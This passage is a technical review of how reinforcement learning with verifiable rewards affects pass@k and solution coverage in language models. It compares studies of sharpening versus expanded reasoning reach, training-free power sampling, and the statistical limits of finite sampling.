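The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p per draw, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A benchmark score averages this over problems. To reduce noise, researchers draw n responses, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones and calculate

1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

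The estimate is the fraction of all groups of k responses that contain a correct one. With one correct response among 256, it is 50% at k = 128 and 100% at k = 256.

Pass@k roughly measures the share of problems whose probability p of being solved in one sample is above 1/k. At k = 256, a problem with p = 1/256 passes about 63% of the time. It would pass almost always if p were ten times higher, and about 10% of the time if p were ten times lower. The curve of pass@k against k therefore carries much the same information as the coverage profile of a target that always answers correctly.

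The failure rate after k draws also gives a lower bound on response coverage, C_resp. Under the best-of-N bound that Huang and colleagues use, the failure rate is at most C_resp/k, so C_resp is at least k times the failure rate. A model that fails on 30.9% of problems at k = 256 therefore has a response coverage of at least 79. There is no matching upper bound, because a single problem with p = 0 makes C_resp infinite.

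Training can raise pass@k at small k and lower it at large k. Suppose a model initially solves each problem 5% of the time, and training raises this rate to 90% on four out of five problems and lowers it to 0.01% on the rest. Pass@1 then rises from 5% to 72%, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 80.5%.

### Starting models catch up at large k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared starting models, mostly Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions trained by RLVR. They tested both on mathematics, code and visual reasoning, with k up to 1,024. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the starting models usually overtook them at k in the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about nine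 points at k = 128.

The trained models also solved few problems that the starting models had missed. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed but failed on four that its starting model had solved.

In a separate run, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others.

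| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The loss at large k was small at first and grew with training, while most of the gain in pass@1 on test problems came in the first 150 steps. There was no such loss on MATH500, an easier benchmark, where each of the six algorithms produced a model with a slightly higher pass@256 than the starting model's 96.2%.

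A weak KL penalty against the starting model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower, which fits the theory that a fixed reference does not necessarily prevent coverage collapse. Drawing 32 responses per prompt instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly at large k. Sampling from the trained model at a higher temperature to restore the variety of its outputs recovered only part of the loss.

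By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on reasoning generated by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, scored well above its starting model across the whole pass@k curve. Its training data included responses that the starting model would rarely or never have produced.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) likewise found that more questions lost a verified success than gained one. Both papers describe particular models and training recipes from 2025, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the outcome.

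### Longer training with reference resets

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) was a direct reply. It uses reference resets like those in the theory by Huang and colleagues, and its developers reported that long training expands the set of problems a model can solve. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a similar recipe, which combines periodic resets with a controlled KL penalty, modified clipping and a selection of prompts that changes during training. The recipe improved the results of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains do not establish whether the starting model could have solved the same problems in more attempts.

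An independent test of a later version, ProRL v2, gives a mixed picture. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared it and 19 other released models with their starting models, using eight responses to each problem. All the starting models already wrote long chains of reasoning. Yang splits each change in pass@1 into three parts:

- Finishing is the gain from answering before the token limit.
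- Reliability is the gain from being right more often once finished.
- Reach is the trained model's success on problems where the starting model finished all eight attempts and got them all wrong, minus the same quantity with the models swapped.

When each model was tested at the token limit used in its own training, the average gains on physics problems were 1.7 points from finishing, 2.6 from reliability and 0.3 from reach. Reach added at most 2.1 points for any model on any of four problem sets. For ProRL v2, which trained for 3,000 steps with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the whole gain on physics came from finishing.

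That result depends on how reach is defined. Yang doesn't count a problem towards reach if the starting model ran out of tokens on any attempt. If such problems counted whenever the starting model never got them right, ProRL v2's reach would be 6.7 points. But some of those problems were within the starting models' ability, because with 64,000 tokens, the starting models of ProRL v2 and other recipes with tight token limits solved 44% of the ones that training had added.

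Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved. For 121 of them, Yang drew 56 more responses per problem from the starting model, which then solved 87. After further sampling and reading, only five of the 144 remained as real differences in physics. ProRL v2 accounted for two of the five, so long training may extend a model's reach a little. Across the recipes, though, the number of training steps hardly predicted reach.

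### Evidence that training can go further

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling average can hide new abilities. RLVR typically draws about eight responses to each problem. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. Further updates on that problem can't raise pass@256, but they can concentrate probability on fewer solutions and make other problems harder to solve. Pass@256 can rise appreciably only on problems where all eight responses are wrong.

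GRPO learns nothing from such problems because it subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. If all eight responses fail, every difference is zero. Chen and colleagues instead give each wrong response a negative reward. This lowers the probability of the wrong responses that the model draws most often and shifts it to other responses, which may include a correct one. Their method, Bayesian boundary gating (BBG), gives these problems the most weight and skips those that the model already solves often.

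They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 passes, and drew 256 responses to each test problem.

| Benchmark | Pass@1, start | Pass@1, BBG | Pass@256, start | Pass@256, REINFORCE | Pass@256, BBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 75.6% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 24.4% | 37.1% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
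| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

BBG preserved coverage on the three larger benchmarks but did not extend it. The ten-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to three problems out of 30.

Chen and colleagues also followed problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary RLVR, but more problems went from solvable to unsolved. Chance alone would produce some of these switches. If a model has a 1/500 chance of solving a problem on each draw, it has a 60% chance of failing all 256 draws and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in a fresh set of 256. Their other experiment provides stronger evidence, because when they restricted updates to problems with no success among eight draws, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on the harder benchmarks.

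Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) achieved a larger gain with outside help. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, they trained five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families in three rounds. Each round began with a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, followed by reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while standard RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. A few well-chosen outside examples can therefore extend coverage considerably, but the result doesn't show that a model's own samples are enough.

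The evidence is harder to interpret for agents, which take several actions to complete a task. *KARL* (2026) reports that a search agent trained from GLM 4.5 Air scored higher with its better of two attempts than the starting model did with its best of 16, and interprets this as learning beyond sharpening. But sharpening alone can produce the same pattern. If training raises the success rate on every problem from 5% to 40%, the trained model has a 64% chance of solving a problem in two attempts, while the starting model has only a 56% chance in 16. The starting model would still solve nearly every problem in 100 attempts. On questions that require combining the results of two searches, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found five that only the trained agent answered and one that only the starting agent answered. The two agents' opening searches were nearly the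 same, and the trained agent's advantage came from how it used the result. This hints at learning beyond sharpening, but six questions are very few.

Tests of factual recall provide some evidence of sharpening. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that trained models had a substantial lead on three question sets at k up to 64, but that the lead narrowed as k approached 256. The paper concludes that training mainly made existing knowledge easier to retrieve.

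### New solutions from familiar steps

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. In the earlier 20-token example, the starting model gets each step right half the time but finds the full answer only about once in a million attempts. Training on easier problems that use the same steps might raise the success rate per step to 90%. The model would then solve the long problem about 12% of the time, although none of the steps were new to it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses this argument to explain how strengthening existing skills can let a model solve problems that were previously out of reach.

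Yang read a random sample of pairs, each containing a trained model's correct solution and its starting model's failed one, and confirmed ten steps that were in the correct solution but missing from the failed one. Nine of the ten appeared elsewhere in the starting model's samples. Whole-response coverage can therefore improve a great deal while the individual steps change little, which fits the theoretical gap between coverage of whole responses and coverage of tokens or steps.

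The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the wider dispute unresolved. It suggests that training sharpens models on tasks they already handle and may produce new behaviour on tasks just beyond their ability.

### Sharpening without training

If reinforcement learning mostly makes likely responses likelier, a different way of sampling might achieve the same thing. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sample from the power distribution

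π_α(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^α, with α > 1

which uses no training and no reward. It is the optimal regularised policy for a reward of log π_ref(y | x) and a β of 1/(α − 1), so a response scores well if the model already considers it likely.

*Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains that sampling from the power distribution differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each next-token distribution separately. Suppose a model chooses opening A 60% of the time and then one of ten equally likely endings. It chooses opening B 40% of the time and then always finishes the same way. With α = 4, sharpening the choice of opening on its own gives A 84% of the time. The power distribution gives B 99.5% of the time, because B leads to a single response with probability 0.4, while each response starting with A has probability 0.06.

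Exact sampling is intractable, so Karan and Du repeatedly propose a changed response and accept or reject it. With one final answer per problem, their method did about as well as a leading reinforcement learning algorithm, and sometimes better. Its main drawback is that it is slow. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a version that is 7 to 40 times faster and matches or beats the original in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

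These results imply that the starting model's most likely whole responses are already good on many standard tasks, but they may not be on harder ones. If the best wrong response is three times as likely as the best right one, sharpening with α = 4 makes it 81 times as likely, whereas a reward for correctness would favour the right one. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tests whether training-free methods explain the gain on hard competition problems. According to its subtitle, reinforcement learning contributes a few decisions that the base model would not make. Sharpening may therefore explain less of the gain on hard problems than on standard ones.

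### What finite samples can't show

A model that fails a problem k times may still succeed on the next attempt. The table gives the highest success rate on one problem that is compatible, at 95% confidence, with no successes in k attempts.

| Draws without a success | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.3% |

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu drew 64 responses to each MATH-500 problem from Qwen3-8B-Base and from Qwen3-8B, the post-trained version, and estimated each model's likelihood quantile. Qwen3-8B had higher quantiles when the acceptable error was fairly large. Below a certain error, both models had an estimated quantile of zero. They concluded that post-training didn't extend the model's support to the hardest problems. But a problem with no success in 64 draws could have a success rate of several percent, and the two models'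 estimates could reach zero because of different problems. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the paper describes Qwen3-8B only as post-trained for reasoning.

Yue and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu all use top-p sampling at 0.95, which discards the least likely tokens at each step, which together hold up to about 5% of the probability. A correct response that needs a discarded token will never appear, however many samples they draw, even though the model gives it a positive probability.

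Pass@k at large k can also overstate ability, because a wrong argument sometimes ends in the right answer. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns about this for tasks with few possible answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would reach a pass@1,024 of 64%. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to school mathematics problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. The starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024 the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing doesn't explain most of the starting models' success, at least on the problems they checked. Guessing is much less of a concern for code, which must pass every test.

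Token limits and answer formats can create false differences between models. Yang selected problems where training had improved scores under a limit of about 4,000 tokens. Under that limit, the starting models scored 44% and the trained models 68%, but with 64,000 tokens the starting models reached 80%. A 32-billion-parameter model seemed to have newly mastered nine problems, but on six of them only the format of the answer had changed.

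"Starting model" can also mean different things. The models in Yang's comparison had already learned to reason from a stronger model's output or through other post-training, and Yang didn't check whether the test problems had appeared in earlier training data. If they had, the starting model's pass@k would include memorised solutions, and reinforcement learning might only make those solutions easier to retrieve. Problems written after a model's release reduce this risk, and Yang's set of recent contest problems includes some.

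### What newly proved theorems imply about coverage

In 2026, AI systems proved conjectures that had been open for decades, so the failures of the small models in these experiments can't show what AI in general is unable to do.

The proofs don't measure a starting model's coverage either. They come from systems that may combine a heavily trained model with many parallel attempts, tools and a program that checks proofs. As in the 20-token example, a search that can check every step may find a proof that the model would almost never write in one attempt. Its success would be evidence that the model covers individual steps well, even if its coverage of complete proofs is extremely poor.

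The starting model might equally have been able to produce a particular proof in ten attempts. To find out, researchers would have to give the same theorem to the starting model alone, draw a known number of responses and count the correct proofs. They would also have to count the theorems on which the full system failed, because a success rate can't be calculated from the successes alone.

### From correct answers to preferred ones

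Some of these findings should carry over to preference training. An annotator can't compare responses that never appear, and repeated updates towards common good responses can make rarer good ones even less likely. The numbers don't carry over, though, because preference training has no list of correct responses. There may be thousands of good summaries of the same post, and people may disagree about which is best.

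One substitute is to count a response as good if it beats a fixed reference response more often than some threshold. Good summaries aren't rare by a loose version of this standard. In experiments by Swamy and colleagues, the 1.4-billion-parameter starting model's summaries beat human-written ones 26% of the time, so finding a better one took about four draws on an average prompt. Much better summaries could still be very rare.

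Noise makes a strict threshold hard to use. If a poor response wins 5% of its comparisons by chance, at least one of 64 poor responses will win with 96% probability, so pass@k based on single labels approaches 100% even for a bad model. Repeated labels help but are expensive. Suppose a good response wins 80% of the time and appears once in 1,000 draws, while the others win 50% of the time. With 25 labels per response, or 25,000 for a single prompt, about two of the ordinary responses would still reach 20 wins by luck, outnumbering the one good response. Using a reward model as the judge avoids this expense, but a search over many responses may then find ones the model overrates instead of good ones.

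Researchers can measure probability ratios more directly, and the published KL divergences already imply a lower bound on averaged coverage. The average of a ratio is at least the exponential of its average logarithm, so averaged coverage is at least e^KL. In the summarisation experiment, the 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with HyPO ended with a divergence of 27.1, which implies an averaged coverage of at least 6 × 10^11. The model trained with DPO had a divergence of 44.9, which implies an averaged coverage of at least 3 × 10^19.

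These ratios are very large, even though a similar starting model already beat human summaries about a quarter of the time. As in the earlier example with 100 paraphrases, much of the difference probably reflects wording rather than quality. For preference training, it would be more useful to measure after each round how often the model's responses to each prompt clear a fixed quality threshold, as scored by a judge not used in training. The experiments with on-policy DPO and XPO reported average win rates, which can rise even if the model stops producing good responses to some prompts.
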